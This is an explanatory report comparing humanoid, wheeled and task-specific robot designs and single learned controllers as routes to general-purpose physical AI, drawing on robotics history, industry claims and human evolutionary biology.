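# Humanoid or Task-Specific Robots as the Path to General-Purpose Physical AI

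## The kinds of robot and the claims made for them

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the material world through a machine. The machine can be an arm on a factory bench, a cart, or a humanoid, which is a robot of roughly human size with a torso, a head and two arms, usually on two legs. People in the field disagree about which of these bodies will do most physical work. Some companies expect one human-shaped product to do nearly every manual job. Others build a different machine for each kind of job and expect that to continue. A few AI laboratories care little about the body and want one controller (the software that turns sensor readings into movement) to run every type of robot.

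All three camps claim generality, but the term "general-purpose" obscures much of their disagreement. A general-purpose robot can take on many different jobs without new hardware and with little new engineering. The first condition concerns the body and the second the controller, and a robot can meet one while failing the other. A walking machine with two good hands could in principle do many jobs, but it will do very few if programmers have to specify every movement. Two arms mounted on a table can't carry anything upstairs, but with the right controller they might both fold shirts and pack boxes.

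The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence uses "general-purpose" to describe software alone. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) presents a model that can run many different robots on many different tasks. Whether a robot should have legs is then a purchasing decision, but it is almost the entire debate for people who apply the term to the robot's body.

### Five kinds of body

The simplest robot body is a fixed arm. Universal Robots' UR5e is an industrial arm with six degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in six independent ways, and it works wherever its owner mounts it. What it can pick up depends on its end effector, the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, a suction cup or a hand.

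A wheeled transport robot carries things from place to place and has no arm. Robust.AI, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks helped to found, builds automated carts that share distribution centres with human workers, according to a New York Times article about Brooks.

A mobile manipulator is any robot that can both move around and handle objects, whatever its shape. One example is Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which moves boxes in warehouses with a single large arm on a wheeled base. A wheeled humanoid has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base. The French company Aldebaran sold one called Pepper, about as tall as a seven-year-old. Figure 03 is a legged humanoid that the company Figure designed around its own control software, Helix, with new cameras and hands.

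The carts and Stretch are task-specific robots: their designers shaped their bodies for one job or a narrow family of jobs. The UR5e fits that label poorly, because a factory can give it a new tool and a new program and use it for a different job. A choice between "humanoid" and "task-specific" therefore leaves out one of the most common kinds of robot.

In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) divide the human-like end of this range more finely. Their full humanoid has a torso, a head that holds sensors and shows where the robot is attending, two arms that work together, two legs, and hands that can reposition an object while holding it. They count robots with only some of these features as variants, and they ask researchers to say which variant they tested and how far the results carry over to the full humanoid.

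| Class | Moves on | Body suited to stairs and uneven ground | Human size | Torso and arms | Dexterous hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Static | Nothing (stays in place) | No | Optional | Yes | Optional |
| M-Wheel | Wheels | No | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| M-Biped | Legs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| M-Full | Legs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" for stairs means only that the body has the physical means to climb them. Whether a given robot does so reliably is another matter, and so is the energy it spends. (Engineers compare ways of moving by cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance travelled, a number without units.)

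Figure 03 belongs in M-Full. Pepper is nearest to M-Wheel, though it is small for the class. Agility Robotics' Digit is an M-Biped because it walks but has carried boxes with simple end effectors instead of fingers. An M-Full robot becomes an M-Biped if its fingered hands are replaced with two-fingered grippers. Stretch and the carts fall outside the scale. Liu and colleagues call the M-Wheel class "mobile manipulator", a narrower use of the term than the ordinary one given above.

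### An old shape with a new controller

Building robots in human shape is one of the oldest ideas in robotics. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, traces it to Waseda University in Tokyo, where researchers worked on two-legged walking in the mid-1960s and built a humanoid, WABOT-1, in the early 1970s. Honda started work on walking machines in the late 1980s and unveiled ASIMO in 2000. Sony developed a small humanoid called QRIO in 2003 but never sold it.

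Brooks also built humanoids. His group at MIT started work on a humanoid named Cog in 1992, and Rethink Robotics, which he founded in 2008, sold thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories around the world. Baxter had two arms, a screen for a face and no legs. Sawyer had only one arm, but Brooks still counts it as a humanoid.

None of these machines became a general-purpose worker. The large change since then has been in how robots are controlled. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) compares two versions of Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas. The earlier one moved haltingly and took second place in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster robots. The current one breakdances and moves odd-shaped items between bins while a person uses a hockey stick to interfere. Engineers used to coordinate each movement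 with hand-written algorithms and simplified equations for the robot's physics. Now they use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network controls a simulated robot through many trials and training strengthens behavior that earns a high score. The result is a "policy", a rule that maps sensor readings to motor commands.

Gill Pratt, who designed that competition and now heads the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), gives much the same explanation in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Gill Pratt Says Humanoid Robots' Moment Is Finally Here* (2026). He says that the robots' brains have caught up, which implies that the bodies were already good enough. That seems right about the body plan, since Waseda built a robot with a torso, two arms and two legs half a century ago. But it understates the mechanical progress a little, because the new Atlas is also much slimmer than the old one. TRI's *Humanoid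 Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up* reports that Pratt still sees the need for real reasoning, limits on data, and cycles of hype as obstacles to deployment at scale.

Any robot with sensors and motors can have a learned controller. If humanoids have improved because of better controllers, the same advances should improve arms and mobile manipulators too, and the case for the human shape has to rest on something other than that improvement.

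Most laboratories now build vision-language-action models to control how robots handle objects. These neural networks turn camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", into robot movements. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes this type of model as a combination of image recognition, language processing and action control. The network produces a short stretch of movement, then repeats the process with new images. Some developers split the work between two networks. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* describes a design in which a slower network chooses the action and a faster one converts it into joint angles and motor torques.

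The language part of such a model lets it draw on knowledge that no robot collected. Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Its staff searched the training data for relevant examples and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some recordings from a public dataset. Given a one-line instruction, the robot got partway through the job after a few false starts, and it did much better when a person talked it through each step. The result is impressive, but the robot is not yet ready to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

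Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. The operator may wear a virtual-reality headset and hold two controllers, or may move one copy of the robot by hand while a second copy follows. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI whom Brooks quotes, says developers usually record a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times and train a network to mimic the recordings.

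Companies also use teleoperation for real work, with remote staff who take over when the model fails. The intervention rate is how often a person must step in, per hour or per task, and it is more informative about a robot than a video is. A guest on Science Friday pointed out that a robot in an impressive clip may have a human operator just out of view, and that companies seeking investment show only their highlights.

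### One shape, many shapes, or one controller

Brett Adcock, the founder and chief executive of Figure, presents the case for the humanoid as a choice between millions of types of robot with one task each and "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks" (Brooks quotes the line to attack it). The case rests on the argument that people have spent centuries fitting doors, stairs, shelves and handles to the human body, so a robot with the same shape can start work without anyone rebuilding the workplace or redesigning the job. Liu and colleagues add that humanoids can learn from the vast stock of recordings of people doing things, which suits few other robots. Another argument is that a company with one product for every customer can make it in far larger numbers than a company with fifty products can make each of them.

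Others have made claims like Adcock's. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. At a conference in December 2025, Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, argued that humanoids' adaptability will make them much better suited to factory jobs than robotic arms (Fortune, 2025). At the same event, Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, complained that household robots can each do only one thing. But Zhan's remedy was to give the robot general intelligence, which concerns its controller rather than its shape, so a wheeled machine with two grippers might also meet her demand.

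The weak point of the argument for a single humanoid shape is how much the robot must be able to do. If the whole advantage is that nobody needs to change the job, the robot must do the job as it stands, including the fiddly parts. Brooks says this requires manipulating objects as well as a person does, and that the builders of humanoids agree.

Advocates of task-specific robots instead start with the job and design the machine to fit it. In *Beyond the humanoid hype*, Moulin (2025), chief executive of the warehouse-robot maker Exotec, asks whether you would rather have your dishes washed by a humanoid or by a dishwasher. He argues that every joint, sensor and motor costs money, and that a dishwasher needs very few of them because its designers abandoned the human way of washing dishes. Even if Tesla built a robot as fast and agile as a warehouse worker, and cheaper, he argues, the warehouse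 would still need specialised machines to get any faster, so it may as well buy them now.

The dishwasher is a slightly weak example, since somebody still has to load it, and loading needs arms and judgement. Moulin's claim is also more modest than his headline. He limits it to the next decade and to structured places where tasks repeat, and he allows that humanoids may make sense in homes and on unpredictable terrain.

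Brooks reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He doubts that today's humanoids can learn the work at all, mainly because their training leaves out touch, and he calls the belief that they will replace human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He instead expects many robots in different forms for different specialised jobs.

One piece of Brooks's evidence is now out of date. He cited fifteen tasks that Holson had proposed as a humanoid Olympics, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand, all of which an eight-year-old could do. Holson thought the hardest might take a year to eighteen months, but he later told Scientific American that robots had done almost all the tasks within three months. He has since published a harder set. The early results count against Brooks's timetable for dexterity, but much less against his view of bodies, because progress in control,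 as with Atlas, need not be limited to one body shape.

Several laboratories have built their strategies on that idea. Physical Intelligence states its aim as "a model that will control any robot to do any task". Google DeepMind has the same ambition. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced the company's newest vision-language-action model in November, and Google DeepMind claims on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page that the model can control robots of any shape or size, from tabletop arms to full humanoids. In this literature, a controller's embodiment is the particular body, sensors and joints it runs, and cross-embodiment learning is training one controller on data from several kinds of body.

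Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company, makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It says that a controller trained on one robot memorises what works for that robot, and that this fails when a leg breaks or a wheel jams. So the company trained a single network on 100,000 different simulated robots, too many to memorise, and then tried it on robots it had left out of the training set. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) reports that when engineers jammed one robot's wheels, the network switched to walking, and went back to rolling once the wheels came free. When they shortened another robot's legs, the network found a workable gait after seven or eight seconds, while a controller trained for a single robot flipped over. These are the company's own showcase results, and they cover only locomotion, so they don't show that one network can handle objects with any hand.

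Physical Intelligence tested whether a skill for handling objects could carry over from one robot to another. It had its π0.7 model fold laundry with a pair of UR5e arms, although it had collected no laundry data on them. Its laundry training data came from a much smaller two-armed robot that moves quite differently. The company then asked the operators who had recorded that data, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, to try the same task on the UR5e arms for the first time. The model's success rate matched the operators'.

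Google DeepMind covered a wider range of robot bodies. In July 2026 it used the same trained network on the humanoid Apollo 2 with two makes of fingered hand and on a pair of Franka arms with a gripper, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With one of those hands, which has 22 degrees of freedom, the humanoid tied knots and sealed a ziplock bag, The Robot Report noted; the Franka arms did tight packing. Adapting to a new body still takes a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

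If this holds up, it undercuts the choice Adcock offers. Millions of types of robot sound absurd mainly because each would seem to need its own engineers and software. A shared controller would remove much of that expense, and Physical Intelligence (2026), in *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, hopes it will make experiments with new robot shapes and uses cheaper. It would also help humanoids, and would leave the choice of body to depend on price, reliability and the job. The parties to this dispute have commercial interests in it. Adcock sells humanoids, Moulin and Brooks sell wheeled warehouse robots, and the laboratories sell controllers.

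### What the word "humanoid" will mean

Brooks also predicts that the argument will end in confusion over what "humanoid" means. Over the next fifteen years, he expects humanoids to get wheels for feet, two at first and later perhaps more. He expects later versions to have one, two or three arms, many with simple grippers and some with suction cups, and other versions to have eyes in their hands or low on the body to watch the ground. Their makers, he predicts, will still call all of them humanoids. He compares this to the term "flying car", which once meant a car that could fly and now means an electric helicopter that can't drive on roads.

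The meaning of "humanoid" has arguably begun to drift already, since Brooks himself classes the one-armed Sawyer as a humanoid and Liu and colleagues allow for stationary bodies. Strong sales of "humanoids" in 2040 could therefore seem to vindicate Adcock even if most of the robots sold were the specialised machines that Brooks foresaw.

In this report, a humanoid is a robot with a torso, a head and two arms that is roughly the size of a person and stands on legs. If it has wheels instead of legs, it is a wheeled humanoid, and evidence about it can support the case for a human-like upper body but not for legs. A three-armed machine on wheels is a mobile manipulator, even if its maker calls it a humanoid.

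## What the "faster horses" analogy proves

In a popular saying, the carmaker Henry Ford remarks that if he had asked customers what they wanted, they would have said a faster horse. As an argument against humanoids, it means that employers who have only hired people will ask for a mechanical person and overlook a machine of another shape that does the work better.

Henry Ford probably never said that his customers would have asked for faster horses. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, authenticates a quotation only if its staff can trace it to a primary source, such as his notebooks, or a reliable secondary one, such as a newspaper interview from his lifetime. The museum's *Henry Ford's Quotations* (2013) reports that nobody has satisfactorily traced the line to him and that it only begins to appear in the early 21st century. O'Toole's *Quote attributed to Henry Ford about customers wanting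 a faster horse* (2011) found no attribution to Ford earlier than 2001, more than fifty years after his death. It also found a similar remark from 1930, when Edward Menge wrote in The Quarterly Review of Biology that breeding faster horses had not brought us the steam locomotive.

The saying also fits the history of the car poorly, because Ford's customers could have asked for a car. Cars existed well before Ford's Model T, as O'Reilly's *Henry Ford Does AI* points out, and some still looked like horse-drawn buggies with engines attached.

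The comparison of humanoids to "faster horses" has no known author. The anonymous blogger euclidian makes a similar point in *On Humanoid Robots*, writing that early trains were not shaped like horses, and that transport would still depend on horses if engineers had always designed for existing infrastructure. On this view, humanoids should be "transient at best".

That argument differs from the one in the saying. A faster horse is still a horse, and the workplace equivalent would be a better-trained employee. A humanoid is more like a mechanical horse, which is new technology in an old shape. Inventors have built both mechanical horses and mechanical men, so we can check the argument against the historical record.

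### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People picture a new machine in the shape of whatever it will replace.
2. The better machine, when it arrives, drops that shape.
3. A humanoid keeps the shape of the worker it would replace.
4. So a humanoid is a transitional design, and a machine of some other shape will supersede it.

The conclusion follows if better machines always drop the shape of what they replace. If they only usually do, the argument creates a presumption against humanoids that a good reason for the human shape can overturn.

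The claim about what people picture explains why they might like humanoids even if humanoids were a bad idea. It doesn't help show that humanoids are a bad idea, because an unimaginative design can still be the right one.

### Who pictures the old shape

Decent evidence suggests that people do picture robots this way. The first robots in fiction were all humanoids, according to Mason's *Should robots be generalists or specialists?* (2026), which recaps his case for specialists in a robotics conference debate. His examples include Maria in *Metropolis* and Gort in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. Other shapes appeared when robotics became an engineering discipline in the 1960s and 1970s. The fiction still has influence. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* notes that Elon Musk and Figure's Brett Adcock have both cited Isaac Asimov's robot stories as formative.

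Mason compares the discovery of other robot shapes to Copernicus moving the Earth from the centre of the universe, and a return to humanoids is, in this comparison, like moving it back out of vanity. The comparison is fun but unfair, because astronomers gave up the old picture when the new one explained the sky better, not because the old one flattered people. Even if humanoids flatter their makers, that isn't evidence that they won't work.

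Some inventors copied people literally. In 1868 Zadoc Dederick and Isaac Grass of Newark, New Jersey, patented a steam-powered man that walked in front of a carriage and pulled it. The design was odd because a mechanical man did a horse's job. It never became a practical vehicle, and an engine that turned the carriage's wheels would have made the legs unnecessary.

The New York inventor Louis Philip Perew later built walking figures for advertising, one of them nearly 2.3 metres tall. They appeared to pull a heavy wagon, but Schnapp explains that the motor was in the wagon. A robotic cow that inventors prepared for the 1934 Chicago World's Fair could moo, chew its cud and squirt a glassful of milk, according to Popular Science's *An electric cow, a robot mailman, and other automatons we overestimated*. Inventors gave these machines an animal or human shape because audiences came to see that,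 so the machines are little evidence of which shape is best for work.

William Brunton, a Scottish engineer, gave his 1813 steam locomotive a pair of mechanical legs that pushed against the ground behind it. The locomotive ran on wheels, but Brunton shared a common worry that smooth iron wheels would slip on smooth iron rails when pulling a heavy load. He added the legs to solve that problem, not because he failed to imagine using wheels. Trials by William Hedley at Wylam colliery, at about the same time, showed that smooth wheels gripped well enough. In 1815 the boiler of one of Brunton's engines exploded and killed bystanders, but the legs were not to blame.

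The legs on Brunton's locomotive failed because they solved a problem that railways turned out not to have. Whether legs solve a real problem is a much better test for a humanoid than whether its designer lacked imagination. Legs on a warehouse robot are a mistake if the floor is flat, but they may be sensible if there are stairs.

### When the better machine drops the shape

Aircraft are the usual example of succeeding by not copying nature. For centuries inventors built wings that flapped. A flapping wing has to provide lift and thrust in the same movement, which at the size of a person takes more power than muscles or early engines could readily supply. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a design with a fixed wing for lift and a separate source of thrust, and aeroplanes have followed that plan ever since. But the Wright brothers still studied birds, and after seeing that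 birds twist their wings to keep their balance, they built a wing that twisted.

The dishwasher is a clearer case, because it doesn't wash dishes the way people do. Josephine Cochrane's machine, patented in 1886, held the dishes in wire racks and pumped hot soapy water over them. Hotels and restaurants bought it first. Most households waited until after the Second World War, partly because few homes had enough hot water to run one.

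The best evidence from robotics that a humanoid can be a transitional design comes from Boston Dynamics. Its founder, Marc Raibert, told Fortune (2023) that the company experimented with a humanoid for handling boxes, which led to a robot that kept several human characteristics but was not really a humanoid. The new robot moved boxes faster, worked longer hours and fitted into tight spaces such as the inside of a truck. This description matches Stretch, the company's one-armed robot on a wheeled base. The example covers only one job, however, and Boston Dynamics still develops its humanoid, Atlas.

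The same company's four-legged robots are harder to classify, because the design failed on a machine for hauling loads but found customers on a lighter one. In 2012 the company introduced LS3, a "pack mule" for the military, which Horse Nation's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Horses?* describes as too loud and cumbersome to be practical. Its smaller, more dog-like successor, Spot, sells for about $75,000.

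The industrial robot arm, the standard factory robot, is also a large counterexample to the claim that better machines drop the old shape. It keeps the shape of a worker's arm but not the rest of the body. Literary Hub's *Why Robots Won’t Be Taking Over the World Anytime Soon* calls the robots that build cars "giant jointed limbs", though the article otherwise argues for designing robots around their task. Engineers call the joints the shoulder, elbow and wrist.

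A more accurate claim is that successful machines keep the features that are still useful. Early cars kept the carriage's seats and wheels because passengers and roads had not changed, but lost the horse because the engine replaced it. This version of the analogy no longer settles anything about humanoids, because someone still has to work out which human features are useful on a robot.

### One job or many

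Most of the machines that outperformed the human shape had a single, well-defined job. Moulin gives two more examples in his case against humanoids, asking whether anyone would harvest a field with an army of humanoids or put one in the front seat of a driverless car.

The economist David Friedman agrees that a car-shaped body is the obvious design for a robot that drives, and he owns a self-driving Tesla. But the Tesla spends most of its time in his carport. A robot chauffeur could drive his old car and then work as his gardener, cook and babysitter. He concludes that single-purpose robots should have whatever body suits the purpose, and that it makes some sense for general-purpose robots to be humanoid. Nobody sells a robot that can do all four jobs, so for now the Tesla is more useful. Still, the dishwasher and the driverless car don't refute his argument about general-purpose robots,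 because each was designed for one job.

The car is a poor example of a specialised machine, because it was a general-purpose vehicle. A Model T took families to church and goods to market, and farmers used its engine to run saws and pumps. Josef Chen, who founded a London company that makes restaurant robots, thinks humanoids will be useful in roughly this way. He told the journalist Key (2026) that they resemble the pick-up truck on a construction site, which people keep "for optionality" while diggers and cranes do the digging and lifting.

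Horses carried riders, hauled wagons and pulled ploughs, and no single machine replaced them. Cars, lorries and tractors divided the work, with different bodies but much the same kind of engine. If this history supports anyone in the dispute about robots, it may be the laboratories that want one controller for many bodies. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, similarly suggested that many robots of different forms could together match what a person can do, without any one of them being general. But an engine only supplies power, while a robot's controller has to track what the robot's hands are doing, so the parallel is weak evidence.

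### Cars needed roads

Cars cross fields less easily than horses do, and they became so useful only because governments and companies paved roads and built filling stations. Anyone who expects robots to develop as cars did is therefore assuming that people will rebuild their surroundings for robots as well.

Supporters of humanoids reject that assumption, since they want robots to have a human shape so that the surroundings can stay as they are. Key reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that real economic growth from AI comes when people do not need to design for robots. The blogger euclidian concedes that this is the hardest argument to dismiss, but objects that a machine made to fit the present world gives people less reason to imagine a different one. That is a fair complaint from a designer, but it is unlikely to persuade a warehouse manager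 who is short of staff.

Both sides can find support in history. The first cars ran slowly and uncomfortably on roads built for carts, and better roads came once there were enough cars to justify them. If robots follow that pattern, a new robot has to be useful in existing buildings before anyone alters them. Railways, by contrast, needed track from the start. This was possible because one company often owned both the track and the trains, and could use earnings from the trains to offset the cost of the track.

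Amazon is in the railway's position, since it runs both the warehouses and the robots. According to Prof G Media, Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and spent the next ten years refitting its warehouses for machines without heads, arms or legs. Prof G Media adds that factories in many industries retool every six to eight years anyway. Households are less able to refit for robots, as the slow spread of the dishwasher suggests. The horse analogy is therefore more convincing for warehouses than for homes.

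Fitting the existing world also helps only if the robot works. In the AIhub discussion, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin called a working robot the big presupposition behind humanoids as drop-in replacements for people. He said a humanoid is the best solution in very few cases today.

### Wings without feathers

Jonathan Hurst uses the history of flight to defend a version of the humanoid. He works at and partly owns Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit. In Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware*, published in Science Robotics in August 2026, he predicts that robots for human spaces will have two legs, an upright torso, two arms and something like a face, but won't otherwise resemble people. He expects people to look back on robots with exact human proportions or five-fingered hands much as we look back on early flying machines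 with flapping wings. Their builders copied birds because they did not yet understand flight, and modern aircraft still have wings but no feathers.

Hurst has a mechanical reason for each feature he keeps. A robot that balances can work in a narrow corridor and still reach a high shelf. Legs can move quickly to a new spot when something knocks the robot off balance, and an upright torso takes up little floor space. Arms at shoulder height can lift a large object from the ground to the top shelf and break a fall. He adds that outward form matters less than dynamics, properties such as friction, inertia and springiness in the joints. A robot can look like a person and still respond quite differently to an unexpected step down.

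This is a better argument than the one about horses because it depends on what each part of the body does. But it suits Digit suspiciously well, since Hurst counts legs as wings and five fingers as feathers, and Digit has legs and no fingers. A company that sold a wheeled robot with elaborate hands could use the same comparison and count legs as feathers. It could add that wheels were never an option in animal evolution, so animal bodies aren't evidence of whether legs are better than wheels. The aircraft comparison is useful only once the mechanical reasons for it are established, and an opponent would have to rebut those reasons.

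### People in the horse's place

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, uses the horse to reach the opposite conclusion. In its *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026), the horse represents the human worker, not the humanoid ("this time, we humans are the horses"). Most road travel once depended on working horses, but within fifteen years very little of it did. RethinkX expects an equally fast and complete change in labour.

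The story is about the speed of replacement, so it doesn't matter what the replacement looks like. But RethinkX tells it at the end of an argument that robots should be shaped like people, where it fits badly because the machine that replaced horses looked nothing like a horse. RethinkX gives separate reasons for the human shape, chiefly that buildings and tools already suit it and that one body can switch jobs with a software update. It also allows that specialised shapes may make sense again after the first decade or so, which is close to the blogger's "transient". The two sides disagree mostly about how long the transition will last and how much money can be made during it.

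So the same history can support a forecast that humanoids will fade or a forecast that they will take over, depending on what the horse stands for, and we can't use it to predict which shape will win. It does establish that a machine needs a better reason for having a person's shape than the fact that a person does the job now. Someone who wants to put legs on a robot should be able to identify stairs it has to climb, and someone who wants five fingers should be able to name a tool that a gripper can't hold.

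## What the human body evolved to do

Another argument against humanoids is that the human body evolved outdoors, long before there were level floors, shelves or pallets, so it may be a poor model for a machine that works indoors.

The argument is that the human body is good at things a robot will never have to do, such as chasing antelope, and that it is a compromise with limits only living things face, such as an animal's inability to grow wheels. Both claims are partly right, but they apply to some features of the body much more than to others.

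### Why people walk on two legs

Humans use very little energy to walk compared with other apes. *Chimpanzee locomotor energetics and the origin of human bipedalism* (Sockol, Raichlen and Pontzer, 2007) found that humans used about 75% less energy to walk than adult chimpanzees, whether the chimpanzees walked on two legs or four. The paper attributes the difference to humans' longer legs and straighter hips.

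A chimpanzee walking on two legs keeps its hips and knees bent, so its muscles have to work hard to hold it up. A person vaults over a nearly straight leg, like an upside-down pendulum. The body slows as it rises and speeds up as it drops, and some of the energy in one step carries over to the next. Human legs also take less effort to swing. *The work to swing limbs in humans versus chimpanzees* (Luciano, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people do about 60% less work than chimpanzees walking on two legs to move their limbs relative to the body, partly because of where the mass sits in the limb and because people take fewer strides per minute.

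Even the way the human foot lands looks specialised. People reliably land on the heel by the age of two. Chimpanzees often land on the middle of the foot, even those that can land on the heel, according to *Heel-strike mechanics reveal evolutionary trade-offs in hominin bipedalism*.

It is less clear that our ancestors first stood up to save energy. In the study by Sockol, Raichlen and Pontzer, the chimpanzees as a group used about as much energy walking on two legs as on four, although most individuals used less one way than the other. Archaeology Magazine reports that Sockol considers those individual results the important ones, presumably because natural selection works on such differences. Sockol's team also examined fossils of early hominins (our relatives since the split from chimpanzees) and concluded that they could have saved energy by walking upright. But monkeys trained to walk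 on two legs use 20–30% more energy that way than on four, according to research reviewed in *Neuromechanical interactions between the limbs during human locomotion*.

The comparison with apes also makes human walking look especially efficient, because apes use a lot of energy to walk. Druelle, Guéry and Narat (2026), in *Energy expenditure of bonobos across their locomotor repertoire*, estimated that a bonobo on all fours uses 10 to 12 joules per kilogram per metre, when the usual prediction for mammals is about 3. For human walking, Lieberman, Bramble and colleagues (2007), in *The evolution of endurance running and the tyranny of ethnography*, use a figure of 0.16 litres of oxygen per kilogram per kilometre, or about 3.2 joules per kilogram per metre. The methods differ, so only the rough sizes are worth comparing. On these numbers, though, upright walking brought an ape's high energy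 use back down to about that of an ordinary four-legged mammal. They give an engineer who isn't starting from an ape no reason to expect two legs to save energy.

*Endurance running and the evolution of Homo* (Bramble and Lieberman, 2004) suggests that long-distance running, as well as walking, may have helped shape the human body. People are poor sprinters compared with most four-legged animals but remarkably good at running long distances. Many of the features that help them do this leave traces in the skeleton, and Bramble and Lieberman use fossils to date the ability to about two million years ago, early in our own genus.

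Researchers have proposed that early humans used endurance running for scavenging and for persistence hunting, in which a runner chases an animal until it overheats. Most mammals cool themselves by panting but can't pant while galloping, so the hunter has to keep the animal galloping. Lieberman and colleagues calculate that a 65-kilogram hunter uses about 700 kilocalories to walk 14 kilometres and 910 to run the same distance. A 200-kilogram animal yields around 240,000 kilocalories.

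Pickering and Bunn objected that early humans lacked the mental ability to track prey and that recent hunter-gatherers rarely practice persistence hunting. Lieberman and colleagues replied that carnivores with much smaller brains track prey, and that hunters with bows have easier methods. About half of the persistence hunts in one set of modern records succeeded. Lieberman and colleagues concede that "we will never know for sure" why or how the ability to run long distances evolved. If they are broadly right, some features of the human body evolved for running long distances in the heat, and a robot that moves boxes around a warehouse doesn't need them.

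### What the hand was for

Researchers disagree more about the hand. People have two basic grips: a precision grip, which holds an object between the thumb and fingertips, and a power grip, which wraps the fingers around it. Young (2003) argues in *Evolution of the human hand* that the precision grip began as a way to throw rocks and the power grip as a way to swing clubs. On this account, chimpanzee-like apes used both weapons against adversaries, and those that used them well had more offspring.

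The shoulder offers some support for the throwing half of this theory. Other great apes usually throw underarm, over short distances and with poor aim. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* reports that a shoulder close to ours first appears with *Homo erectus*, though this is not direct evidence about fingers.

An older explanation is that the hand adapted to making and using stone tools. *Hafted technologies likely reduced stone tool-related selective pressures* points to our long, strong thumb, a muscle that bends its tip forcefully, and broad fingertip pads that spread the load. But Wells (2005), in *Tool Culture, the Baldwin Effect and the Evolution of the Human Hand*, explains that hands suited to tools appear before the earliest known tools. Wells suggests that earlier tools were made of wood or other plant material, or were natural objects that people barely altered,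 and that archaeologists can't see them in the record. This is plausible but hard to check.

Other researchers have proposed that the hand's proportions evolved to make a good fist. The anthropologist Mary Marzke thought punching was more likely a side effect of having nimble hands for tools, as Wayman reported in Science News.

This dispute over the hand's origin matters less for robots than it might seem to, because a structure that evolved for one purpose can serve another. Biologists call this exaptation. For example, grips that evolved for swinging clubs and aiming stones can also hold hammers and screws. So we can't infer from the hand's origin that it is bad at packing boxes, but an engineer can test directly whether it is.

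### What evolution could not build

Evolution could only modify existing bodies. Our ancestors inherited four limbs, so to free two for carrying, they had to walk on the other two. An engineer can put two arms on a base with four wheels, and can add a third arm if the job requires one. Animals also have to grow, and every part has to stay alive throughout, whereas a robot is assembled from finished parts.

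No animal moves on wheels, which is the best-known example of such a limit, if it is one. The nearest thing in nature is the bacterial flagellum, in which a microscopic rotary motor spins a corkscrew-like tail.

In his 1981 essay "Kingdoms Without Wheels", the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that anatomy explains why animals lack wheels. A wheel must turn freely, so no blood vessel or nerve can connect it to the body. *Counterfactual Question of the Day* quotes him asking how "blood, nutrients, and nerve impulses" would cross the gap if our feet were wheels. Wheels would also have had to evolve in small steps, and half a wheel is probably no use to an animal, so natural selection would not have preserved it.

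The anatomist Michael LaBarbera gave more weight to terrain as an explanation in his 1983 paper "Why the Wheels Won't Go". Wheels work very well on hard, level ground, but rolling resistance can be five to eight times as high on medium to hard soil as on concrete, and ten to fifteen times as high on sand. A wheel may also be unable to climb an obstacle taller than about 40% of its height. Science Musings (1993) leans towards LaBarbera's explanation, noting that engineers already pass electricity and lubricants across rotating joints, so nature could in principle do something similar.

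Some historical evidence also supports LaBarbera. Middle Eastern societies had used wheels for centuries, but the Columbia historian Richard Bulliet concluded that wheels disappeared from the region between about 200 and 500 AD, and in most areas did not return until after 1800, because camels moved goods more cheaply (Columbia News' *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels* describes the research). According to the University of Houston, one boy could handle six camels, while a single cart needed a driver and several thirsty oxen.

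If Gould is right that animals have legs because they could not have wheels, engineers cannot infer from animals' legs which is better. LaBarbera's explanation implies that legs are better than wheels, but only on ground such as soil, sand and rocks.

### What robots are missing

Engineers can avoid some of biology's limits, but they also lack some of its materials. The Achilles tendon stretches when a runner's foot lands and returns part of that energy at push-off. Most robots drive their joints with motors and gears, which recover much less. Bone and skin can also repair themselves, while a technician has to service a worn gearbox. Human skin is dense with touch sensors, and Brooks's main argument against today's humanoids is that their training lacks touch data.

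Human proportions evolved together with tendons, muscle and skin, so a robot can copy the proportions and still miss much of what makes the human body work well. This weakens any argument that evolution has already tested the humanoid design. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics similarly put dynamics ahead of outward form.

### Bodies that evolved in a computer

Simulation lets researchers search for good bodies without starting from an ape's body, as human evolution did. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved the bodies of virtual creatures together with their controllers, work that *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) describes as pioneering. Engineers now call designing a body and its controller together co-design.

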